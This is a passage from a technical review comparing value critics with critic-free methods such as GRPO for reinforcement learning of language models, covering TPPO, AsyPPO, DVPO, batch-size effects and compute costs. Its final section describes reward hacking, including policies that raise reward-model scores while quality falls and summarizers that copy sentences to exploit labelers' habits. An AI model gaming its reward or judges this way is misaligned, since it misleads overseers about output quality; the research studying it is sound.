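Wang and colleagues also ran the largest of these continuation tests, with about 5.9 million continuations. At five stages of training, they took 512 answers from a Qwen3-8B-Base policy and estimated the value at nine points in each. They then measured how often the critic correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell between neighboring points. The PPO critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last, no better than random guessing. In one answer, the policy made a false claim that reduced its chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose slightly.

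Many true changes are so small that sampling noise determines their measured direction, which pulls the result toward 50%. But in a separate experiment with a fixed policy, a standard critic still got just 51.2% of the directions right when the researchers counted only changes larger than one standard error.

Their method, TPPO (tracking-value PPO), builds the critic from changes in value. With right-or-wrong rewards, the value is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives its change when the policy adds token $a_t$:

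$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)} .$$

Each token shifts the log-odds of success. If the value is 0.4, the odds are 2 to 3. A token that is six times as common in answers that go on to succeed as in those that go on to fail multiplies the odds by six, to 4 to 1, which raises the value to 0.8.

TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It trains on the final outcome with a classification loss, like the critic of Venkatraman and colleagues. Each token's number affects every later prediction, so its gradient collects the errors from the rest of the answer:

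$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T} (V_t - R),$$

where $c_i$ is the number for token $i$. All tokens share the same reward, but they no longer receive the same training signal.

The fixed-policy experiment isolates the effect of this design on accuracy.

| Critic | Direction right, all changes | Direction right, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
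| Standard, classification loss | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO, classification loss | 52.7% | 53.9% |

TPPO is only slightly better than chance. Its effect on the policy was far larger. Average math accuracy rose from 34.6 to 41.6 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5 to 45.9 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Smaller critic errors may partly explain this, because the main runs used $\lambda = 1$, where the size of the error matters more than whether the critic gets the direction of a change right. On answers to competition problems that the models had not trained on, TPPO's predictions were closer to the true values than PPO's at every point tested.

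The paper also reports that TPPO gets the sign of the advantage right 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO from the second stage on. This is weaker evidence of better tracking, because at $\lambda = 1$ any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives the right sign. The advantage is then the reward minus the value, which is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. TPPO's predictions always stay in this range, but a standard critic's can fall outside it.

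TPPO's "shared head" is a single output layer in the critic that produces both the starting log-odds and the later changes. The term does not refer to sharing a network between critic and policy. A version with two output layers was less stable.

### Smaller, frozen and better-informed critics

Other fixes change the critic's size, training data or inputs. Studies of these fixes evaluate the resulting policies or use measures other than a continuation test, so their results are weaker evidence about value error.

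Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, replaced the large critic with two small ones and averaged their predictions. If each critic's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors have correlation $r$, the error of the average has variance $\sigma^2(1+r)/2$. Two critics that start from the same pretrained weights and train on the same data make nearly the same errors, so averaging them barely reduces the variance. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each critic on a different half of the answers to every prompt.

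AsyPPO improved on ordinary PPO by more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% for 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and it used about 20% less peak memory. More accurate values may account for only part of the gain, because AsyPPO also changes which tokens get a bonus for randomness and ignores the advantages at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most. In one experiment, ignoring those advantages alone added about 6 points.

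The experiments with a single small critic are more informative about capacity. A critic with 1.7 billion parameters could guide a policy with 8 billion but not one with 14 billion, which needed a critic with 4 billion. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics together also worked for the 14-billion-parameter policy. Within AsyPPO, larger critics also gave better results, but using more than two critics brought no comparable gain. A critic that shared the policy's trunk would always have the policy's capacity. This advantage of sharing doesn't show up in the usual comparisons, because the separate critic in them is as large as the policy.

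Huang, Wang and colleagues (*Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, 2025) trained a value model on preference data and froze it before RL. They argue that when the reward model is fixed, a critic trained on its scores gains no information beyond what is in the preference data. Their method, DVPO (decoupled value policy optimization), therefore drops the reward model and the online critic, and uses the frozen value model's predictions as advantages.

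| Test data | Llama3 8B, frozen model | Llama3 8B, PPO critic | Mistral 7B, frozen model | Mistral 7B, PPO critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, same source as training | 68.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 57.6 |
| HH-RLHF, a different source | 63.3 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 53.8 |

The accuracies in the table measure how well each model's judgments of finished answers agree with the ratings or preferences recorded in the dataset. PPO's critic learns a different skill, predicting the reward that the current policy will receive. DVPO's frozen model would have to infer this from sample answers that show how the policy behaves, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its guidance may fail if the policy changes a lot. In their tests on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, DVPO still scored higher than PPO, with 39.2 versus 36.3 for Llama3 8B and 24.7 versus 19.4 for Mistral 7B.

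Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic information that the policy doesn't have. At $\lambda = 1$, the gradient stays unbiased if this privileged information includes the solution to the problem and the other answers to the prompt with their rewards, but not if it includes feedback on the answer in progress. The extra input can't make an ideal critic less accurate, because an ideal critic can ignore whatever doesn't help, but it may make a real one less accurate.

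The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy in four settings: two with reasoning puzzles, one where the policy predicts what a program does, and Sudoku. In all four, the privileged critic explained more of the variance in rewards than an ordinary critic and led to a higher reward. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn over many turns. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid, while a critic that sees the solution only has to compare the grid with it. The method doesn't depend on having a reference solution, because it also helped in the programming task, where the critic instead read the other three answers and their rewards.

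Their second method, TETHER, is for critics that can't yet be trusted. It mixes the critic's prediction with RLOO's baseline, the average reward $b$ of the other answers to the prompt:

$$b_{\text{TETHER}} = (1-\rho)\,b + \rho\,V_\phi(s_t).$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at zero, and after each batch the program moves it toward the value that would have predicted the rewards best. The new weight applies only to later batches, which keeps the gradient unbiased. If RLOO's baseline has a typical error of 0.2 and the critic has an independent error of 0.1, the best weight on the critic is 0.8 and the mixture's error is 0.09, slightly lower than the critic's alone. In training, the weight usually settled between 0 and 1, so the critic and RLOO's baseline each had information that the other lacked. TETHER earned more reward than the critic alone on all four tasks tested.

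### What is known about shared critics

The critics in the three continuation tests had their own networks and training settings, yet their estimates still failed to track most of the changes in expected reward within an answer. Using a separate network prevents the critic's training from altering the policy's weights, but it doesn't ensure that the critic's value estimates are accurate.

None of the five comparisons of shared and separate critics in language models includes a continuation test. The closest measurement is the correlation between SAPO's predictions and actual returns, which doesn't show how large the errors are. It is therefore still unknown whether sharing raises or lowers value error in a language model.

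The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues' detached head. Its advantages had the same sign as estimates from continuations for 77% to 89% of actions, compared with roughly 50% for a standard separate critic in the TPPO experiments. But the head evaluated whole actions instead of passages in a math solution, and it trained on averages over several continuations, while a standard critic trains on one reward per answer. Its higher accuracy may be due more to these better training targets than to where it got its input.

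Both proposed causes of flattening should also apply to shared critics. The loss splits in the same way whichever network makes the predictions, and neighboring states overlap just as much in the policy's trunk. Sharing adds another problem, because the thousands of redundant value gradients from each answer would also change the policy's weights. Training the value loss at only a few positions might both improve a shared critic's predictions and disturb the policy less. SAPO may already benefit from this.

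## Head-to-head tests of critics against critic-free methods

Published comparisons of PPO with critic-free methods disagree about which is better. In the earliest ones, the results depended heavily on how much PPO bootstrapped from its critic. In later experiments, the number of answers per update and the critic's training before RL also mattered.

### How lambda affected the early comparisons

Ahmadian and colleagues made an influential case against using critics in RLHF. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

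| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, $\lambda = 1$, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Average of all past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | The other answer's reward | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | Mean reward of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

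In a separate test, removing PPO's clipping barely affected the reward, so the gap between PPO and the vanilla policy gradient probably comes from bootstrapping. With Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four answers. A critic that initially undervalues unfinished answers would make answers shorter, but the paper does not test this explanation.

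When the critic served only as a baseline, it did about as well as a running average of rewards with Pythia and 3 points worse with Llama. RLOO's lead is harder to interpret because it samples more answers to each prompt, which gives it more data at each step as well as a better baseline. The answers were also too short for a critic to help much by tracking changes in value within them.

GRPO comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project to train a model for mathematics. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), GRPO leaves out the critic because it takes a lot of memory and is hard to train when only the last token earns a reward. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, add that the policy is already competent when RL begins, while the critic still has to learn to predict the policy's returns.

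An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model that uses 2.4 billion parameters for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source programs, but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it needed less tuning, memory and computation.

Other developers chose PPO for similar tasks. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open project that applied RL directly to pretrained models, reports stable training at $\lambda = 1$ and instability at 0.95. It also compares its 32-billion-parameter model with one that DeepSeek trained from the same model family, but the two projects differed in many ways besides the use of a critic. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Logic-RL project found that PPO at $\lambda = 1$ clearly beat GRPO and REINFORCE++,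 a critic-free method that normalizes rewards over the whole batch.

A comparison at $\lambda = 0.95$, where PPO relies heavily on bootstrapping, is therefore weak evidence about critics in general. But $\lambda$ doesn't explain every disagreement, since PPO at $\lambda = 1$ clearly won in Logic-RL but only came close to GRPO in DeepSeek's test.

### Tuning effort and small differences

Two small comparisons used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO after 250 steps. Accuracy made up 90% of the score, and correct formatting made up 10%.

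In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and tested it on other tasks. These included BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Test | Before RL | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
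| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

PPO and GRPO differ by about 1 point at most, and the table gives no measure of variation between training runs. DAPO scored highest, but its lead over GRPO is not evidence against critics, because neither method has one. DAPO differs from GRPO in how it averages the loss over tokens, how it clips and whether it uses a KL penalty. Dynamic sampling, DAPO's rule for replacing groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, added over 25% to the time per step and did not improve accuracy.

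The experiment also shows how much a method's ranking can depend on tuning. GRPO did best with a KL penalty of 0.0075 or 0.01 and much worse with 0.04, the strength DeepSeekMath had used. At 0.04, GRPO might well have finished behind PPO. For PPO, Lian varied the learning rate and the bonus for randomness, but reports no tests of different values of $\lambda$. Even if each method is tried with equally many settings, a comparison is unfair if the search leaves out the setting that matters most for one of them.

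### Varying the batch size

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that most comparisons use a single batch size. They carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the number of answers per update, the amount of bootstrapping and the task.

All runs used the same policy loss, which multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its probability when sampled. Tokens with a ratio outside 0.5 to 5 contribute nothing to the loss. GRPO and PPO differed only in how they calculated advantages. GRPO used groups of up to 16 answers to the same prompt, while PPO used a separate critic and one answer per prompt. At each batch size, both methods trained on the same number of answers per update.

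PPO adjusted $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

In a long answer, the final reward then has a direct weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage. The researchers tried $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.5 and 1.5, which give weights of 0.005%, 14% and 51%, and labelled these settings heavy, moderate and light bootstrapping in their tables.

The math experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on problems with checkable answers and measured its average accuracy over five benchmarks, with three runs per setting. The long-task experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B as a terminal agent, which types commands into a computer for up to 64 turns and earns a reward if the result passes hidden tests. The agent's score is an average over two benchmarks, with only one training run per setting.

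| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Math | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Math | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Math | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Math | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Math | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
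| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO did better than GRPO with small batches on both tasks, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. Wei and colleagues counted a method as leading if its average exceeded the other's by more than two standard errors of the difference. The next table gives the outcomes by this rule and also includes their longest runs on HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, with episodes of 200 actions.

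| Task | Heavy bootstrapping | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO leads at 65,536 | PPO leads at 65,536 |

In the language-model experiments, GRPO overtook PPO only when PPO bootstrapped heavily. On HalfCheetah, PPO with less bootstrapping still led at the largest batch. This lead came from a better baseline, since PPO scored almost the same at $\lambda = 1$ as with light bootstrapping at every batch size.

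The HalfCheetah critic's input included the reward accumulated so far in the episode, which makes up a growing part of the final score. A language-model critic usually has no such running score, for example when a coding task ends in a single pass or fail. HalfCheetah may therefore overstate how long a critic's advantage lasts in language-model training.

The language-model critics also received information hidden from the policy: the reference solution in math, and the grading tests and target result in the terminal tasks. In math, removing this information from PPO with light bootstrapping changed the benchmark average by at most 0.3 points, so the extra information doesn't explain PPO's results there. The researchers don't report this test for terminal agents.

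Another reason the terminal results are less certain is that each setting had only one training run, so the standard errors reflect only repeated evaluations of the same trained model. Both PPO versions led at sizes 128 and 512, by 2.9 to 5.9 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The experiments used only one small model for each task. Every critic had its own network, so the results don't show how a shared critic like SAPO's would compare with GRPO as batches grow. The policy's learning rate was the same at every batch size, but large batches give less noisy gradients and might have benefited from a higher rate.

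### Why larger batches favor GRPO

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely each method's gradient matches the direction of the true policy gradient $g$. They consider direction because a gradient's overall length has little effect in modern optimizers.

Let $\mu$ be a method's average gradient over unlimited data. The method's alignment, $c$, is the cosine between $\mu$ and $g$. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers $c$, and more data can't raise it. The noise scale, $v$, is the variance of the gradient from one answer divided by $\|\mu\|^2$. It is the square of the kind of noise-to-gradient ratio that Aitchison and Sweetser measured in Atari games.

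Averaging over $B$ answers divides the variance by $B$, so the average squared length of the batch gradient $\hat{g}_B$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{g}_B\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2\Big(1 + \frac{v}{B}\Big).$$

The part of $\hat{g}_B$ that points along $g$ has an average length of $c\,\|\mu\|$, because the noise averages to zero. Dividing this by the typical length of $\hat{g}_B$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat{g}_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + v/B}} .$$

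The approximation is good when the gradient's length varies little between batches. With small batches, noise dominates and a low $v$ matters most. As $B$ grows, the expected cosine approaches $c$.

In a made-up example, PPO has an alignment of $c = 0.6$ because its critic introduces bias, and $v = 100$ because the critic removes much of the noise. GRPO has $c = 0.9$ and $v = 1{,}000$. Its alignment is below 1 because dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts.

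| Answers per update | PPO, expected cosine | GRPO, expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\, v_{\text{GRPO}} - c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\, v_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\text{PPO}}^2} = \frac{0.36 \times 1{,}000 - 0.81 \times 100}{0.81 - 0.36} = 620 .$$

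If less bootstrapping raises PPO's alignment to 0.85 and its noise scale to 200, the crossover moves from 620 to about 6,400 answers. If the critic serves only as a baseline, its errors no longer lower PPO's alignment, which is then about 1. In this model, PPO would then lead GRPO at every batch size as long as PPO's noise scale is lower. With very large batches, the lead in the example approaches 0.1, the difference between the two alignments. PPO's lead over Dr. GRPO, whose alignment is also 1, would shrink toward zero.

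Longer tasks can also delay the crossover. The gradient for one answer is the reward times a sum of terms, one for each action. The terms are uncorrelated, so if each has an average squared length of at most $C$, the sum of $H$ terms has an average squared length of at most $CH$. If the final reward is between 0 and 1, the gradient's variance is also at most $CH$, so it can grow in proportion to the number of actions. If both methods' noise scales grew tenfold, the crossover in the first example would move from 620 to 6,200.

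Wei and colleagues tested the model in HalfCheetah and Pendulum, a simpler task in which the policy swings a pole upright and balances it. They estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes, measured $c$ and $v$ with batches of 65,536, and used the formula to predict the cosines for smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO after the first 500 updates, and it had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

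They did not test the formula's predictions on language models. In language model training, the optimizer adjusts the step for each parameter separately, and some of the answers come from slightly older policies, so the cosine predicts progress less exactly. The formula also compares gradients for a fixed policy, while in a real run each method trains its own policy, so the methods soon learn from different answers.

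### Larger models and one answer per prompt

Shen and colleagues tested their separate critic on models with 1.5 to 397 billion parameters, mostly on math and science problems. With several answers per prompt, they compared S3AC with GRPO-X, their updated version of GRPO. With one answer per prompt, they compared it with REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE, which use the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. The table gives average benchmark scores.

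| Model | GRPO-X, groups | S3AC, groups | REINFORCE++, one answer | FlashREINFORCE, one answer | S3AC, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.5 | 31.4 | 25.0 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 76.4 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 80.9 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 85.1 | 87.3 | – | – | – |

S3AC did better in every row except one, where FlashREINFORCE beat it by 0.6 points on R1-Distill-1.5B. However, in all but the 397-billion-parameter runs, S3AC also used its critic to choose prompts, favoring those that the critic's prediction and earlier results suggested the policy would solve about half the time.

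A separate experiment with the 35-billion-parameter model tested S3AC with prompts drawn at random, to isolate the effect of prompt selection. With groups of answers, S3AC scored 79.0, still 2.6 points above GRPO-X. With one answer per prompt, it scored 74.4, 4 points above REINFORCE++, although this run used half as many prompts per batch. The critic and its training recipe therefore seem to account for a good part of the gain. The comparison is cleanest for the largest model, where both methods drew prompts at random, but GRPO-X had an extra control on randomness that S3AC did not use.

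With one answer per prompt, both critic-free runs of the 35-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse. REINFORCE++'s outputs became longer and far more random, while FlashREINFORCE's became shorter. S3AC kept most of its gains through 1,600 updates. For this model, the table uses each run's best checkpoint, so it understates the critic-free runs' decline.

These competing methods lacked a baseline for each prompt, although providing one does not require a full critic. Choi and colleagues' POISE, for example, gets its baseline from a small probe and scored higher than DAPO in their tests. A comparison with such a method would show how much S3AC gains from predicting values within the answer. The comparison with GRPO-X comes closer, because groups already provide a baseline for each prompt. S3AC led GRPO-X by 0.6 to 4.1 points. The paper does not assess how much results vary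 between training runs.

### Agents that finish at different times

Groups cause another problem in asynchronous training. Ordinary training waits until every episode in a batch is complete. Agents' episodes vary so much in length that waiting leaves many processors idle, so asynchronous programs update the policy as episodes finish. But GRPO can't compute advantages until the slowest episode in a group ends, and the policy may have changed several times since the fastest one ended.

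*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by using a critic and one episode per prompt. The paper compares this method, SAO, with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that uses Python programs to solve math problems. Each batch had 128 episodes, from 128 prompts for SAO and 16 for GRPO. The table gives accuracy on the contest AIME 2025 and on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems.

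| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's token filter | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO, one critic update per batch instead of two | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, critic's attention layers also trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of recent rewards for the prompt, no critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

SAO's token filter drops every token whose probability has changed too much since the policy sampled it, whereas PPO's clipping keeps such a token's gradient if it would undo the change. The filter alone accounts for 9.3 of the 13.1 points between ordinary GRPO and SAO on AIME, and 16 of the 20 on BeyondAIME. Without it, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores in the table come from before the collapse. VAPO, which has a critic but not this filter, collapsed after about 90 steps.

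The remaining lead of about 4 points depended on how the critic was trained. When the critic was updated once per batch, or when its attention layers were trained, SAO beat filtered GRPO on one of the two benchmarks and lost on the other. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, SAO solved 29.8% of the 500 tasks and filtered GRPO solved 27.0%, a difference of 14 tasks that could be due to chance.

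Hou and colleagues also simulated a setting in which the policy gets feedback on only one answer per prompt, which rules out comparing a group of answers. The preferred writing style changed twice during training. After each change, the policy recovered faster with a critic than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference.

SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without it. This version lost to GRPO on single-turn reasoning but won on multi-turn agent tasks. The paper's own method uses GRPO's advantages until the critic has learned enough, then switches to one answer per prompt. It matched or beat GRPO early in training and did better later. The gains of critic-based methods on reasoning may therefore come partly from what the critic learned before RL began.

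Hou and colleagues reported their math results at only one batch size, 128. PPO also led at that size in Wei and colleagues' terminal runs. Larger batches might have narrowed SAO's lead over filtered GRPO.

### Equal rollouts, equal compute and critic warm-up

Comparing the methods at the same number of answers per update favors the critic-based method, because it ignores the extra computation needed to train and run the critic. S3AC took 27% to 40% more time per policy update than GRPO-X. With equal total compute, GRPO could generate more answers or make more updates.

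Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time for each run. On the terminal tasks, PPO with moderate bootstrapping and 128 answers per update took 91 GPU-hours and scored 33.8. GRPO needed 512 answers per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. At 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. In math, PPO was also more efficient at small budgets. GRPO with 1,024 answers per update reached the highest average score, 48.3, and used less compute than any run with larger batches.

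The estimates exclude the critic's warm-up, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal tasks. Several runs can share one pretrained critic, but for a single run the warm-up adds its full 50 GPU-hours. This raises PPO's total from 91 GPU-hours to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's 342.

Comparing batch sizes also leaves out the answers used to warm up the critic. The terminal critic trained on 16,000 episodes before RL, and PPO with 128 episodes per update used another 25,600 during RL. The total was 41,600, compared with 102,400 for GRPO at 512 per update. In math, the critic's warm-up took 3,200 answers, as many as an entire RL run at 4 answers per update. PPO therefore used twice as much data as GRPO at that size, which could explain much of its lead there. At 16 answers per update, the warm-up added only 25%, and PPO with moderate bootstrapping scored 45.2, slightly more than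 the 44.9 GRPO scored with 64 answers per update.

The warm-up for S3AC's 35-billion-parameter critic was much larger and included 327,680 answers, more than 40% as many as the group run trained on during RL. Some came from stronger policies from earlier experiments, so the critic had trained on long correct answers that the starting policy rarely produced. GRPO-X had no comparable use for this data.

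Shen and colleagues also tried a critic warmed up on only 65,536 answers, all from the starting policy. After 1,600 updates, the policy trained with this critic scored 79.9, compared with 80.8 for the policy whose critic had the larger warm-up. Both scores are well above GRPO-X's best of 76.4, so the data from stronger policies explains only a small part of S3AC's lead. However, both runs also used S3AC's other improvements.

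Whether to compare methods at equal episodes or equal compute depends on what each episode requires. Generating episodes took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal tasks, and the estimates exclude the computers on which the agents ran their commands. If each episode also requires paid tools or a slow simulator, comparing at equal episodes is more informative. Total compute is the better measure for short math answers, which are quick to generate and check.

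## Reward hacking and the critic

Most of the head-to-head tests used tasks where a program could check the answer. With a learned reward model or an AI judge, a policy can earn more reward while its answers get worse. A critic could be involved in three failures, only one of which is reward hacking.

| Failure | Measured reward | Critic's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits a flaw in the reward | Rises while quality falls | Can be accurate |
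| The policy exploits the critic's errors | Stalls or falls | Too high for the text the policy moves toward |
| The policy lowers its own value estimate | Unchanged | Too low |

Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to a padded answer that people would rate 0.3. A critic that predicts 0.9 has no value error, so a better critic would not fix the problem. But if the critic predicts 0.9 for an unfinished answer that ends up with a reward of 0.2, bootstrapping can reinforce a bad token, as in the earlier example, and lower even the measured reward. A better critic or $\lambda = 1$ would prevent this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists dependence on the critic and reward hacking as separate limitations of PPO.

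### Why training does not push the value estimate down

The advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is $G_t - V(s_t)$, so a policy could in principle raise its advantages by lowering $V$. This risk seems greater when the policy and critic share a trunk, because policy updates then also change the critic's predictions.

Standard training gives no gradient in this direction, because it treats the advantages as constants. For one token inside PPO's clipping range, the objective is $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ and its gradient is $\hat{A}_t \nabla \rho_t$. If a programming error let the optimizer differentiate through the advantage as well, the gradient would gain a second term:

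$$\nabla\big(\rho_t\,(G_t - V(s_t))\big) = \hat{A}_t \nabla \rho_t - \rho_t \nabla V(s_t).$$

The second term lowers the value estimate at every token. The value loss would push it back up, and with a weight of $c_V$ on the squared error, the critic would settle about $1/(2c_V)$ below the true value. At $c_V = 0.5$, the estimate would be about 1 point too low, on a task where the reward may range only from 0 to 1. A separate critic would develop the same error if the program applied this gradient to its weights, so the error does not depend on sharing weights.

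Training also doesn't reinforce text for lowering the critic's predictions, which would favor low estimates indirectly. Suppose the critic correctly predicts a 0.6 chance of success, the policy writes "I may be wrong here", and the prediction falls to 0.4 although the chance is still 0.6. At $\lambda = 1$, the phrase has an average advantage of zero. Later tokens get advantages that are 0.2 too high, but this baseline error doesn't change the expected gradient. At $\lambda = 0$, the phrase gets an advantage of −0.2, so training discourages it. Bootstrapping therefore favors text that raises the critic's predictions.

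The exception is a baseline that depends on the text it evaluates, such as the one Choi and colleagues computed from the model's internal states for each answer. Policy updates can also lower a shared critic's predictions by accident, but PPO does not favor such updates, and the value loss corrects the predictions afterward.

### Hacking with a shared critic, a separate critic and no training at all

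The standard sign of reward hacking is that human preference rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained a series of policies against the same early reward model with different KL penalties, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that stayed fairly close to the supervised model improved. Policies with weaker penalties moved further away, and the reward model's scores kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less.

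All of these policies had a separate critic, so separation does not prevent reward hacking. The project also found a similar peak in quality without training a policy. The researchers sampled several summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, which measures word overlap. Taking more samples improved quality only up to a point. Enough selection on a flawed score is therefore sufficient to cause reward hacking.

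*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the earlier OpenAI project, which used a shared critic. Its summarization policies learned to copy sentences from the source text. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in their summaries were copied, and labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. The researchers suspected that the labelers, who also supplied the training data, were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, so the policies may have exploited this habit. The two projects differed in model size and in how they collected preferences, so comparing them doesn't show which critic design makes hacking worse.

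### Sharing a network with the reward model

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to share parameters between the policy and the reward model, hoping that joint training would keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. This differs from sharing parameters with a critic, because the reward model defines the reward the policy should maximize, while a critic only predicts it.

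Several attempts to train one network as both reward model and policy failed because the two tasks had very different amounts of data. The reward model had at most 60,000 human labels, while the policy trained on 2 million episodes. Keeping the network good at both tasks would have taken many passes over the labels, which leads to overfitting. A shared critic doesn't have this problem, since every rollout supplies a new target for it. Santacroce and colleagues later avoided the imbalance by training both heads of their model on the same preference data.

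Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that using one model as both policy and judge can limit reward hacking. Their 7-billion-parameter model translates planning problems into a formal language, and a solver checks whether the translation has a solution. A policy can cheat by dropping a goal or a constraint, which makes the problem easier to solve. As a judge, the same model predicts whether the solver will succeed, and as an editor, it repairs failed translations. The judge's score adds to the policy's reward.

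Their theorem concerns small changes to the policy that raise its reward without making its translations more correct. In a separate model with $P$ parameters, the largest gain from such a change grows as $\sqrt{P}$. In a shared model, they count only changes that leave the judge and the editor unaffected. This limits the changes to the policy's own small output head, which has $h$ parameters, so the largest gain is of order $\sqrt{h}$. But an optimizer that minimizes a summed loss can also make changes that worsen the judge if they lower the total loss. Restricting changes to the output head would also limit useful changes to the policy.

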